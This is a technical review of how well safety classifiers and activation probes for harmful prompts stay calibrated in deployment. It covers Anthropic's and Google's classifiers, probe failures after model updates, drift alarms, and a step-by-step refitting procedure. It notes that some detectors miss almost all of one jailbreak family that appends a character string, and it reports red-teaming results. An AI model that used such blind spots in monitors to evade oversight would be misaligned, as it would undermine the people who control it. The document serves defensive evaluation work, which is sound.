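The averages don't show that the detectors almost never catch some attack families. SAA is a family of jailbreaks that wraps a request in a template and adds a string of characters to the end. With the threshold from ToxicChat, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3, even though its AUROCs for this family were 0.94 and 0.92. On Llama-3, MTK flagged 3.2% of benign prompts, 16 times the rate for SAA prompts.

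A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate (FPR). If every attack scored higher than exactly 92% of benign prompts, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that lets 95% of benign prompts through would catch none of the attacks. The result on Llama-2 was similar, with detection of SAA rising from 11.4% to 100% when the threshold moved from an FPR of 5.4% to one of 7.6%.

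That narrow band of scores therefore contains 88.6% of the SAA prompts and 2.2% of the benign ones, for an LR of about 40. Scores above the band have an LR of about 2. Neither logistic regression with a positive slope nor isotonic regression can reproduce an LR that falls as the score rises. If other attacks get the highest scores, the LR for all attacks together may still rise with the score, but it would be wrong for SAA.

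The SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request and might score alike for that reason, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 versions with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the added string, it caught 93.5% and 96.9% respectively, so the low detection on these two models evidently comes from the string rather than the repeated request.

SAA is an extreme case but not the only one. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a language model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% on at least one sizeable attack family.

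Adding examples of a missed attack to a detector's reference data can improve detection of that attack but weaken detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones and recalibrated, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA and cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who updates the reference data has to measure the LRs again for every kind of attack.

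### One toxicity score on three platforms

Human labels from real traffic are rarer than chat logs. Wu and Resnick collected some for Google's Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is. They took about 1,150 comments each from Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, all on news stories from August 2021, and had five crowdworkers judge each comment. They then fitted a separate Platt curve for each platform.

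All three curves showed that the scores overstated the probability of toxicity. Fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 were toxic by majority vote. A comment with that score was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two platforms.

That difference alone doesn't show that the LR varies between platforms, because the base rates differ too. Wu and Resnick estimate that 12.9% of the YouTube comments they studied were toxic, compared with 7.8% on Reddit, so the prior odds on YouTube are about 1.8 times those on Reddit. If the LR were the same on both platforms, a score that meant a 30% chance of toxicity on Reddit would mean about 43% on YouTube. Dividing each curve by its platform's prior odds would show how much of the difference remains, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

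They also estimated how much toxicity each platform had in every week of 2022, first assuming that the score distributions within each class had stayed the same since August 2021, then assuming instead that the calibration curve had stayed the same. The choice of assumption changed the estimates much more than sampling error did. Late in 2022, Twitter/X was estimated to be less toxic than Reddit under the first assumption and more toxic under the second. Nobody labelled comments from those weeks, so the data don't show which assumption is right.

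In May 2022 the Perspective API changed, and Wu and Resnick noticed that many comments received much lower scores. They rescored their labelled comments from 2021 with the new version and fitted new curves. A given score now meant a higher chance of toxicity than before.

The estimates that assumed a stable curve stayed fairly level through the change, while those that assumed stable class distributions dropped sharply. Wu and Resnick take this as one reason to prefer the stable curve for this task, since real toxicity probably didn't fall that week. The argument is suggestive at best, because assuming a stable curve dampens any change in the scores, as they explain elsewhere in the paper. The estimates would therefore have looked steady even if the assumption was wrong.

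### A fixed probe on an updated model

Customers of a commercial service can keep the same input text when the classifier changes, but a probe's input changes when the language model it monitors is updated, because the new version produces different activations for the same text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of such updates. They trained linear probes on one version of a public model, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then ran the same probes and thresholds on the next version. The prompts came from two safety datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, so the study isolates the effect of the model update and does not measure the effect of a change in users.

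In the worst case, when Mistral-7B went from its base to its chat version, the FPR on Aegis 2.0 rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and the share of harmful prompts flagged rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. As a result, the LR of a flag fell from about 39 to about 5. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a flagged prompt is harmful would fall from 3.8% to 0.5%.

The new LR would be low with any set of harmful prompts. The true-positive rate (TPR) can't exceed 1, so

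LR of a flag ≤ 1 / FPR = 1 / 0.1512 = 6.6

Other updates had smaller effects or effects in the opposite direction. Every FPR in the table except the first comes from applying Shire and Kim's reported average change to the 1% target.

| Update | Dataset | FPR after | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | LR before | LR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 15.1% | 39.6%, 79.1% | 39 | 5.2 |
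| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8% | 41.3%, 68.1% | 41 | 10 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat | WildGuardMix | 2.3% | 77.3%, 83.9% | 77 | 37 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat | WildGuardMix | 1.0% | 74.3%, 69.7% | 74 | 68 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat | WildGuardMix | 0.06% | 73.8%, 36.5% | 74 | about 660 |

After the last update, a flag is much stronger evidence of harm than before, though its LR of 660 is based on only about three false alarms. The update is still bad for the operator because the probe misses most harmful prompts, which raises the LR of no flag from 0.26 to 0.64.

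Shire and Kim ran 18 such tests in two phases. The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first phase. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. Most first-phase tests measured a change from a base model to a chat model, and all of them used raw text without the usual chat formatting. A company that runs a chatbot would rarely make such a change, so the second phase is probably the better guide to ordinary updates. The phases differ in several ways, and Shire and Kim don't attribute the gap to any one difference.

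AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in every test, too little to signal a problem. A published set of criteria for detecting outdated probes relies on AUROC and would have passed all 18. In the running example, where log LR = 1.5 s, suppose an update raises every score by 1. The ranking of harmful and benign prompts doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same. But the correct map is now log LR = 1.5 s − 1.5, and the old map overstates every LR by a factor of 4.5.

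Real updates come fairly close to this simple pattern. In the second phase, Shire and Kim rescaled the old benign scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then counted how many crossed the threshold. In 57 of 63 cases, which included other layers of the same models, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in FPR. The same was true in 17 of the 22 cases where the FPR had changed appreciably. The intercept and slope of a logistic regression can correct for a shift and a stretch, so refitting should work well after most of these updates, provided that the harmful scores moved in a similar way.

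The size of the change also depends on the kind of benign prompt. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the FPR on WildGuardMix rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of XSTest's unsafe-sounding safe prompts. An operator who checks only ordinary benign prompts after an update could miss a large increase in false alarms on prompts about sensitive subjects.

Safety training may damage the calibration of a chatbot's probe more than general fine-tuning does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on three datasets. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, the FPR was off its target by a factor of about 10 on average across the model's layers. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it was off by a factor of about 1.6. Each result comes from a single training run, so the pattern may not hold.

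### Re-setting the threshold on stored prompts

After an update, the operator can run 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This takes one pass over the prompts and no new labels. In the nine tests of the first phase, Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold this way brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

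In the worst case, the repaired probe flagged 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. The LR of a flag was about 35 with the repair, 5 without it, and 39 before the update. The operator can't calculate this LR from benign prompts alone, but can get the missing TPR by running stored harmful prompts through the new model.

The repair works because the stored prompts and the test prompts come from the same dataset. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which re-setting a threshold on prompts from a different population left the FPR off target. An operator who had stored Dolly prompts, for instance, could restore a 5% FPR on Dolly after every update and still flag 20% of what real users send. Stored prompts correct for a change in the model, while a change in the users calls for fresh ones. (Drift alarms, which *Operating-Point Failure* also tests, belong with the repairs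 in the next section.)

### Anthropic's refusal rates on Claude traffic

Developers can measure their classifiers on their own traffic, and Anthropic has published some of its results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples, which a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, so the LR of such a refusal can't be much above 2.

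A later version, which screened for chemical-weapons content, was far more selective. Sharma and colleagues chose its thresholds to catch as many synthetic jailbreaks as possible while keeping false positives on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, below fixed limits. For example, refusals of multi-turn WildChat queries could rise by at most half a percentage point. On 5,000 conversations sampled at random from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The chatbot blocked 95% of synthetic jailbreaks with the classifiers and 14% without them. If all the extra refusals were mistakes, a flag had an LR of roughly 200 to 250 for attacks like the synthetic ones.

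Human red-teamers, who were paid to find ways around the safeguards, spent thousands of hours on the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, but they did not target the version with the low refusal rate. The robustness of the first version should not be combined with the refusal rate of the second, because that would give a likelihood ratio that neither version had.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set two of several later classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In the first week after deployment, one refused 0.073% of production traffic and the other 0.038%. WildChat thus overestimated the refusal rate, whereas Dolly had underestimated the FPR in *Beyond AUROC*. The two classifiers' production rates also differed by about a factor of two, although they guarded different Claude models and so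 may not have received the same traffic. A developer with access only to WildChat couldn't have predicted either rate closely.

The final system screens every exchange with a linear probe and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring traffic without blocking any of it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. If harmful requests are rare, nearly all the escalated exchanges were benign, so an escalation has an LR of at most about 18 (1/0.055).

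A refusal rate is not an FPR, since some of the refused requests may be harmful. With π for the base rate,

refusal rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the FPR can't be much higher than 0.05%. Suppose the system catches 90% of real attacks, which is not a published figure. If 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, a refusal has an LR of about 1,800 and a 2% chance of being correct. If 1 in 10,000 is an attack, the LR is about 2,200 and the chance is 18%. The base rate is unknown, but a tenfold increase in it raises the estimated LR by only about 20%.

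The LR depends on the TPR, which Cunningham and colleagues don't report for live traffic. They measure robustness by how often red-teamers found a serious jailbreak, which was once in about 198,000 attempts for the final system. That rate can't be converted into the share of harmful requests that the system flags. They also don't say which data they used to set the final system's thresholds, or how many of the refused requests a human reviewer judged harmful. They mention training data that is more representative of production traffic as one possible improvement.

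### Google's error rates by type of input

Kramár and colleagues disclose more about their calibration data but less about live traffic. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the threshold using validation data that included ordinary user traffic, with personal information removed, and attacks collected by security experts. They used benign prompts unrelated to coding for validation and only coding prompts for testing, to test the threshold under distribution shift.

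At that one threshold, the LR of a flag from the probe they selected varies by a factor of about 20 between types of input:

| Benign inputs and attacks compared | FPR | TPR | LR of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts, ordinary benign requests | 0.7% | 91.4% | 131 |
| Short prompts, benign cybersecurity questions | 6.7% | 91.4% | 14 |
| Very long prompts | 1.2% | 97.0% | 79 |
| Multi-turn conversations about security | 11.5% | 73.8% | 6.4 |

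The numbers in the last row are rough. Every FPR the paper reports for multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that only 61 of those conversations were benign.

Some of the other designs failed on long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe caught every long attack, but its flag had an LR of only 1.2 because it also flagged 82% of long benign prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ones. The simplest linear probe flagged only 0.5% of long benign prompts but missed 99% of long attacks, for an LR of 1.7. On short prompts, a flag from either probe had an LR of about 80, so a provider that measured LRs only on short prompts would not detect either failure.

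The long prompts are partly artificial, since Kramár and colleagues made them by surrounding real coding questions or attacks with public code. The paper gives neither the threshold for the probes now running in Gemini nor the share of live traffic they flag.

### Harmful examples from outside the traffic

None of these chatbot studies takes its harmful prompts from a random sample of a service's own traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues use published jailbreaks and count each of the twelve families equally, although some are surely more common in practice. The attackers also did not try to evade the detectors. Anthropic uses synthetic jailbreaks and attacks from people competing for bounties, and Google uses expert-written, machine-generated and transformed attacks.

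The LRs here therefore combine an FPR measured on data close to real use with a TPR measured on other data. Many of these LRs also concern attempted attacks rather than harm. *Beyond AUROC* manually audited 40 jailbreak responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and found that only 3 contained harmful content someone could act on.

The ceiling of 1/FPR doesn't depend on the harmful examples, so a high FPR is enough to show that a flag is weak evidence. MTK with the Dolly threshold flagged 27.2% of ToxicChat prompts on Mistral, so its flag could not have an LR above 3.7 there even if it caught every attack. A low FPR alone doesn't establish a high LR. A filter that refuses 0.05% of traffic might have an LR in the thousands, but if real attackers have learned to write prompts that it passes, it might refuse attacks no more often than ordinary requests.

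## Ways to fit calibration to deployment, and how well they work

A developer can match deployment most closely by having people label a random sample of the service's own traffic, because every topic, language and kind of attack appears in it in the right proportion. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents that do offensive security work, comes close to this design. Five graders labelled every tool call in 100 agent runs. The sample kept violations at their natural rate because adding more would have distorted precision, which depends on the base rate. A developer who only wants LRs can add fairly sampled harmful examples, as in a case-control study.

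Violations made up 7.7% of the tool calls, so a small sample contained plenty of them. Random sampling requires many more labels when harm is rarer. To collect 200 harmful inputs, half to fit the map and half to test it, a developer would need to label about 20,000 inputs at a base rate of 1 in 100, and about two million at 1 in 10,000.

Benign calibration data take far less work to obtain than harmful data. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 prompts contains about one harmful prompt, so a developer can treat the whole sample as benign without labelling it. For a threshold with a true FPR of 1%, counting that harmful prompt as benign raises the measured FPR by less than 0.01 percentage points. The shortcut fails only at very high scores, where a large share of the few remaining prompts are harmful, but labelling those few takes little work.

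### Sampling by score band

Harmful inputs turn up faster if the developer labels a larger share of the high-scoring prompts, but the fit then has to undo that selection. Here is an invented service with a million prompts and 1,000 labels in each of three score bands:

| Score band | Prompts | Labelled | Harmful among the labelled | Weight | Estimated harmful | Estimated benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
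| High | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Middle | 50,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 500 | 49,500 |
| Low | 948,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 948 | 0 | 948,000 |

Each labelled prompt's weight is the number of prompts in its band divided by the number labelled in that band. The weighted totals are 900 harmful and 999,100 benign prompts. The high band contains 44% of the harmful prompts and 0.16% of the benign ones, for an LR of about 280, and the middle band has an LR of about 11. Without the weights, those LRs would be 3.3 and 0.13, and a score in the middle band would look like evidence that a prompt is benign. In a logistic regression, the developer weights each example in the fit, then subtracts the log of the weighted class odds, here 900/999,100, from the fitted log-odds.

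Harmful prompts in the low band are still hard to count. If the band contained another 900 of them, a sample of 1,000 would still have a 39% chance of missing them all, and the correct LRs for the other two bands would be half as large as estimated. Finding one wouldn't make the estimate reliable either, because its weight of 948 would double the estimated number of harmful prompts. The classifier handles these attacks worst, and their number determines how reassuring a low score should be. Red-teaming can supply examples of them, but it can't show how often they occur in traffic.

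*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Its chance of sampling an item is proportional to the item's views times its risk score plus a small constant, which keeps low-scoring items in the sample. In three policy areas, it found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Pinterest uses it to estimate how common violations are, but the same weights work for fitting an LR.

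In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues with 10,000 labels and a violation rate of 0.5%, weighting by the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but using the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights. A poor score makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. When the simulated score was made worse at separating the classes, the intervals widened by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. This is reassuring because classifiers for rare categories are often badly calibrated, according to *Low-Shot Validation* (2021).

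Language models could make two million labels affordable. Pinterest uses one to label more than a million items a day, at about 5% of the cost of human review. But a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of benign items would produce about 2,000 false positives in a sample of two million, or ten for every real attack. People would have to check all of the roughly 2,200 marked items, which is feasible, but they would not see the attacks that the labeller missed, which may well be the same ones that the classifier misses. Human labels have errors too. In *ScopeJudge*, agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

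### Keeping the likelihood ratio and updating the base rate

If only the base rate has changed, the old LRs still hold and the developer needs just one new number. Saerens and colleagues published a way to estimate it without labels in 2002. In terms of LRs, it works like this:

1. Start with any guess π for the base rate.
2. Compute each input's chance of harm, π × LR / (π × LR + 1 − π).
3. Take the average of these chances as the new π, and repeat until it stops changing.

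Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and flags 2% of this week's traffic. Starting from 50%, the estimate moves to 11%, 3% and 1.8%, and settles at 1.1%. The method of Lipton and colleagues reaches the same answer in one step:

base rate = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The formula is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. If the FPR on this service is really 2%, the estimated base rate is still 1.1%, even though there may be no harmful traffic at all. When the true base rate is 1 in 10,000, an error of one percentage point in the FPR is a hundred times as large as the base rate itself. Re-estimating the base rate from unlabelled scores is therefore hardly ever reliable for rare harm, even when the assumption behind it is nearly true.

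Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested the method of Saerens and colleagues under favourable conditions, resampling five datasets so that only the class shares changed. They applied the correction to Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to options the customer lists. Jev has no training base rate for a new task, so they used its average prediction instead. The correction lowered ECE by 1.8 percentage points on a hate-speech dataset, where ECE before any shift was 27.9%, and by 2.7 points on financial news. On the other three datasets, the change was not statistically significant. Recalibrating on labelled data reduced the error much further.

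No base-rate correction could have fixed all of Jev's error. Jev gave the correct label a probability of exactly zero on about 7% of the hate-speech examples, and multiplying zero by new prior odds still gives zero. This is another reason to limit extreme LRs.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a gate that passes on a model's answer only when the answer looks reliable, aiming for 90% of the passed answers to be correct. The model sorted requests to a virtual assistant by intent, and about 6% of the original requests fitted none of the intents. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, the original gate's precision fell to 75.3%. This result concerns precision on an ordinary classification problem, not LRs for harmful prompts.

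| Repair after the base-rate shift | Precision | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with the true class shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighting with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |

The gate met its target with the true shares but withheld more than half of its answers. With estimated shares, it answered more requests but missed the target.

Priye and colleagues then left the requests unchanged and turned some confident correct answers into errors. For a safety classifier, this would be like a new policy forbidding what the old one allowed. Reweighting can't correct for this change, because the inputs are the same as before. When 5% of those answers changed, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, with the gate answering 51.7% of requests. When 10% changed, no threshold passed the test, which is unsurprising because the target allows only 10% errors.

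### Reweighting old examples to resemble new traffic

When the mix of inputs changes, a developer can keep the old labelled examples and count some of them more heavily. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = p(x in new traffic) / p(x in calibration data)

In the earlier case, sensitive prompts made up 5% of the benign calibration prompts but 30% of benign traffic. Each sensitive prompt therefore gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each ordinary one gets 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. The weighted FPR is then 6.7%, the correct value for the service. However, the unequal weights make the estimate less precise. With these weights, 1,000 benign examples are worth about 430 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares).

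The method assumes that each kind of input keeps its label and its score, and that every kind in the new traffic also occurs in the calibration data. The weights are easy to compute for a few known topics. For free text, developers usually train a logistic regression to tell old inputs from new ones and use its odds as the weights. The weights are likelihood ratios, with "new" and "old" in place of "harmful" and "benign", so the regression's odds need the same correction for class odds.

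Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this weighting on four safety classifiers, using their internal representations of each prompt. The weights were meant to repair prediction sets, which list the labels that remain plausible for an input and should include the true one 90% of the time. For three of the four classifiers, the regression gave every old example the same minimum weight, so the weighting had no effect. This happened because each prompt was a vector of 768 to 4,096 numbers and there were only 300 calibration examples, which let the regression separate old from new perfectly. Part of this was overfitting. For one classifier, Leong split a single dataset at random, and the regression still told the halves apart with 94% accuracy on the training examples, but did no better than chance on examples it hadn't been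 trained on.

Compressing the vectors to 32 numbers raised the share of prediction sets that included the true label on a set of public jailbreaks, from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Even then, Llama Guard's weights gave the 300 examples an effective sample size of only about 20. At 128 numbers, the weights for both models collapsed again. Leong did not measure this gain on the other kinds of shift, such as paraphrased prompts.

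The test provides little evidence about likelihood ratios, because all the calibration examples were benign and all the new inputs were harmful. Reweighting benign examples cannot show how harmful prompts score. Reweighting only the benign examples to resemble current traffic is more promising, since that traffic is nearly all benign. Harmful inputs are too rare in traffic to estimate weights for them.

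### Calibrating within groups

Reweighting must be redone each time the traffic changes. Multicalibration is meant to avoid this by making the predicted probabilities correct within many overlapping groups of inputs as well as on average. In the earlier example of two kinds of prompt with the same score, a single curve gives both a 47.5% chance of harm. A calibration map that also uses the kind of prompt gives 5% for one and 90% for the other, and these probabilities stay correct in any mixture of the two.

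Linder and colleagues prove that multicalibration is sufficient for unbiased estimates of how common a class is under covariate shift. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while a multicalibrated estimator's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in two applications, one using employment rates across US states and the other using a language model's classifications of political texts from four countries. For this result to apply, the calibration data should cover the main features on which the populations differ. For example, an English-only calibration set can't produce a correction for Korean prompts, however many groups it distinguishes.

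*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of calibration by group that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The developer lists features, such as country or age, without defining groups. A set of decision trees uses those features and the model's own score to find regions where the predictions are too high or too low, and corrects the log odds there. Because a correction in one region can make predictions worse in another, the procedure repeats with the corrected score as input until the loss on held-out data gets worse. In live comparisons, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models, it improved ECE for 86%. These are strong results for calibration by group, but they cover Meta's models in general, not safety classifiers specifically.

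Multicalibration produces probabilities, so it doesn't protect against a change in the base rate within a group. To add this protection, an operator can store a likelihood ratio for each group and multiply it by that group's current prior odds. This still wouldn't protect against a new mix of attacks within a group. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends multicalibration beyond covariate shift by using the label as well as the input to define groups.

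Every extra group needs its own data. Priye and colleagues calculate how many accepted examples are needed for an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision when the true error rate is 5%. One group needs 179, while fifty groups need 450 each, or 22,500 in all. If the true error rate is 9%, just under the 10% allowed, each of the fifty needs 13,407. Collecting enough data for LRs is harder still because harmful examples are scarce, and 100 in each of fifty groups would be 5,000. A few broad groups are more realistic, perhaps with one shared slope and a separate intercept for each.

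### Refitting from audited labels

All these repairs go out of date, so an operator also needs to notice changes and collect new labels. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a procedure for doing both with Llama Guard 3. Probes read the classifier's internal state and estimate the chance that its verdict is wrong, with one probe and Platt curve for "safe" verdicts and another pair for "unsafe" ones. When these estimates get worse for long enough, an alarm goes off. The operator then labels 300 current examples, refits the probes and curves, and tests them on 300 others. The update passes if the share of harmful examples caught and the share of safe ones blocked are both within 5 percentage points of their old standard. Otherwise the operator labels more examples, for up to four rounds.

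Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes by mixing a category of harm that was new to the probes into a benchmark's examples. The loop repaired the probe in 79 episodes, using a median of 600 labels. With as many labels as the data could supply, it succeeded in 87, but the other 13 still failed even with thousands of labels. In one of those 13, fine-tuning the classifier and then refitting the probe brought the probe back to standard.

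The 79 repairs were less of an improvement than they appear. Only 44 of them caught a larger share of harmful examples than the old probe did, and the median gain over all 79 was 1.4 percentage points, so many episodes had little damage to repair. The repairs also took little labeling effort because the benchmark is rich in harmful examples and a language model supplied the labels. On a service where 1 in 10,000 prompts is harmful, a random audit of 600 prompts would probably contain no harmful ones.

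Refitting the curves also contributed little to the system's performance. Separate probes for the two verdicts raised agreement with the operator's policy by 0.8 to 5.3 points, while separate calibration curves added less than 0.03. The probes helped because they used information that isn't in the classifier's score. An API customer who sees only the score doesn't have that information, and probes that read only the score caught far fewer of the harmful examples that the classifier had missed.

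The alarm is the weakest part when harm is rare. In a separate test, it went off in all 100 runs, but typically only once the new category made up 11.5% of traffic. On a service where 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, attacks would have to increase more than a thousandfold to reach that share. Labelled checks can also be slow. The monitor that Priye and colleagues tested detected a 2.5% change in outcomes only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. The alarm also missed the final new attack in two of five sequences when Sandoval and Topcu introduced one category after another and updated the alarm's reference data each time.

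Alarms need representative calibration data as much as LRs do. Leong's alarm compares the latest scores with a stored reference sample and goes off when the two distributions differ too much. Its false-alarm rate was 4.3% on the benign prompts used to set it up, but 23.4% on a benign mixture that also included creative writing, code and longer conversations. Recalibrating on that mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. Leong ran this test on only one classifier. Creative writing was the main cause of the false alarms, and the classifier flagged 62% of those prompts as unsafe. If they were all benign, a flag on creative writing could not have an LR above 1.6.

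An overall alarm can also miss a change confined to a small part of the traffic. *DriftGuard* (2026), which monitors toxicity classifiers, therefore tracks signals such as identity-targeted abuse separately. It then updates the classifier on deliberately chosen hard cases. Those cases may be good for retraining, but they are a poor basis for LRs unless the operator knows how likely each one was to be chosen.

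### Calibrating before launch

Before launch, a developer has no traffic to sample, so the only options may be a broad calibration set pooled from many sources or a correction that needs no labels. Pooling can still be useful after launch, because developers can't match a calibration set to attacks that don't exist yet, and a wide collection of older attacks may represent next month's attacks better than last month's do.

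Logs of real users, such as WildChat, are probably a better stand-in for deployment traffic than curated prompts. For Anthropic's classifiers, refusal rates on WildChat predicted those in production to within a factor of three, which is usable as a first guess, whereas thresholds set on the curated Dolly prompts caused far more false alarms on real prompts than intended. However, a developer can't tell before launch how far the logs differ from deployment traffic.

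Pooling all the calibration data into one LR is harder to defend. For the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, a flag on a short prompt had an LR of 131 against ordinary requests and 14 against benign security questions. A calibration set with equal numbers of the two benign kinds gives a single LR of about 25. That figure depends on a proportion the developer picked, and it is wrong for both groups. Keeping the sources separate takes no extra work and lets the developer reweight them once deployment traffic arrives.

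Methods that don't use labels have a weaker record. The base-rate correction improved Jev only modestly, even when the data were designed to satisfy the correction's main assumption, and contextual calibration made one guard model far worse on some datasets. A few hundred labels can help more. Iqbal and colleagues found that a classifier fine-tuned on 100 to 250 labelled examples outperformed Jev on hate speech, where the classes were common enough for such a small sample to be useful.

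The argument about unknown attacks applies only to the harmful half of the calibration set. Benign traffic is available from the first day, or earlier if the developer runs the classifier in the background without blocking anything, as Anthropic did for a month. The benign half often matters more for the LR of a flag. If the TPR turns out to be 45% instead of 90%, that LR halves, but if the FPR turns out to be 20% instead of 1%, it falls by a factor of 20. The LR of no flag depends more on the attacks. Combining a broad, regularly extended collection of attacks with a benign sample from the service is therefore better than pooling both halves, and far cheaper than labelling two million prompts.

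### A procedure

1. **Define the input population.** Write down which service, languages and types of input the LR is for, which policy defines harm, and which version of the classifier produces the scores. If another filter runs first, the population is what that filter lets through.

2. **Sample.** Draw several thousand benign inputs at random from traffic, or from logs of real users before launch. Collect harmful inputs from score-band samples, red-teaming and public attacks, and record the source of each and, where it is known, its chance of selection. Set aside part of both classes for testing, and keep variants of one attack template on the same side of the split.

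3. **Fit.** Use scores on the logit scale, weights that undo the selection, and some regularisation. Subtract the log of the weighted class odds, unless the two classes already have equal weight. Add an intercept for a group only if the group has enough examples of both classes.

4. **Check Cllr by group.** Compare each group's Cllr with the value after refitting on that group alone. Compare the LRs directly as well, because Cllr can miss large errors. For the probe with the pooled LR of 25, using the pooled LRs on ordinary requests raises Cllr only from 0.246 to 0.259, although the LR of a flag is too low by a factor of five. Where a group has too few harmful examples, its FPR still gives the ceiling of 1/FPR.

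5. **Limit extreme LRs.** Cap them according to the number of independent benign and harmful examples. With 5,000 benign inputs, an LR of 100,000 has no support.

6. **State where the LR applies.** Publish the population, the date, the number of examples in each group and the source of the attacks alongside the map. Decide in advance what happens to inputs outside that population, for instance by sending a sample of them to reviewers.

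7. **Set triggers for refitting.** Rescore the stored examples after any update to the classifier, to the instructions it receives or to the model that a probe reads. Refit when the flag rate in any large group moves beyond its usual range, when reviewers find a new kind of attack, or when the policy changes. Label a small score-band sample on a fixed schedule too, because alarms are likely to miss changes in rare attacks.
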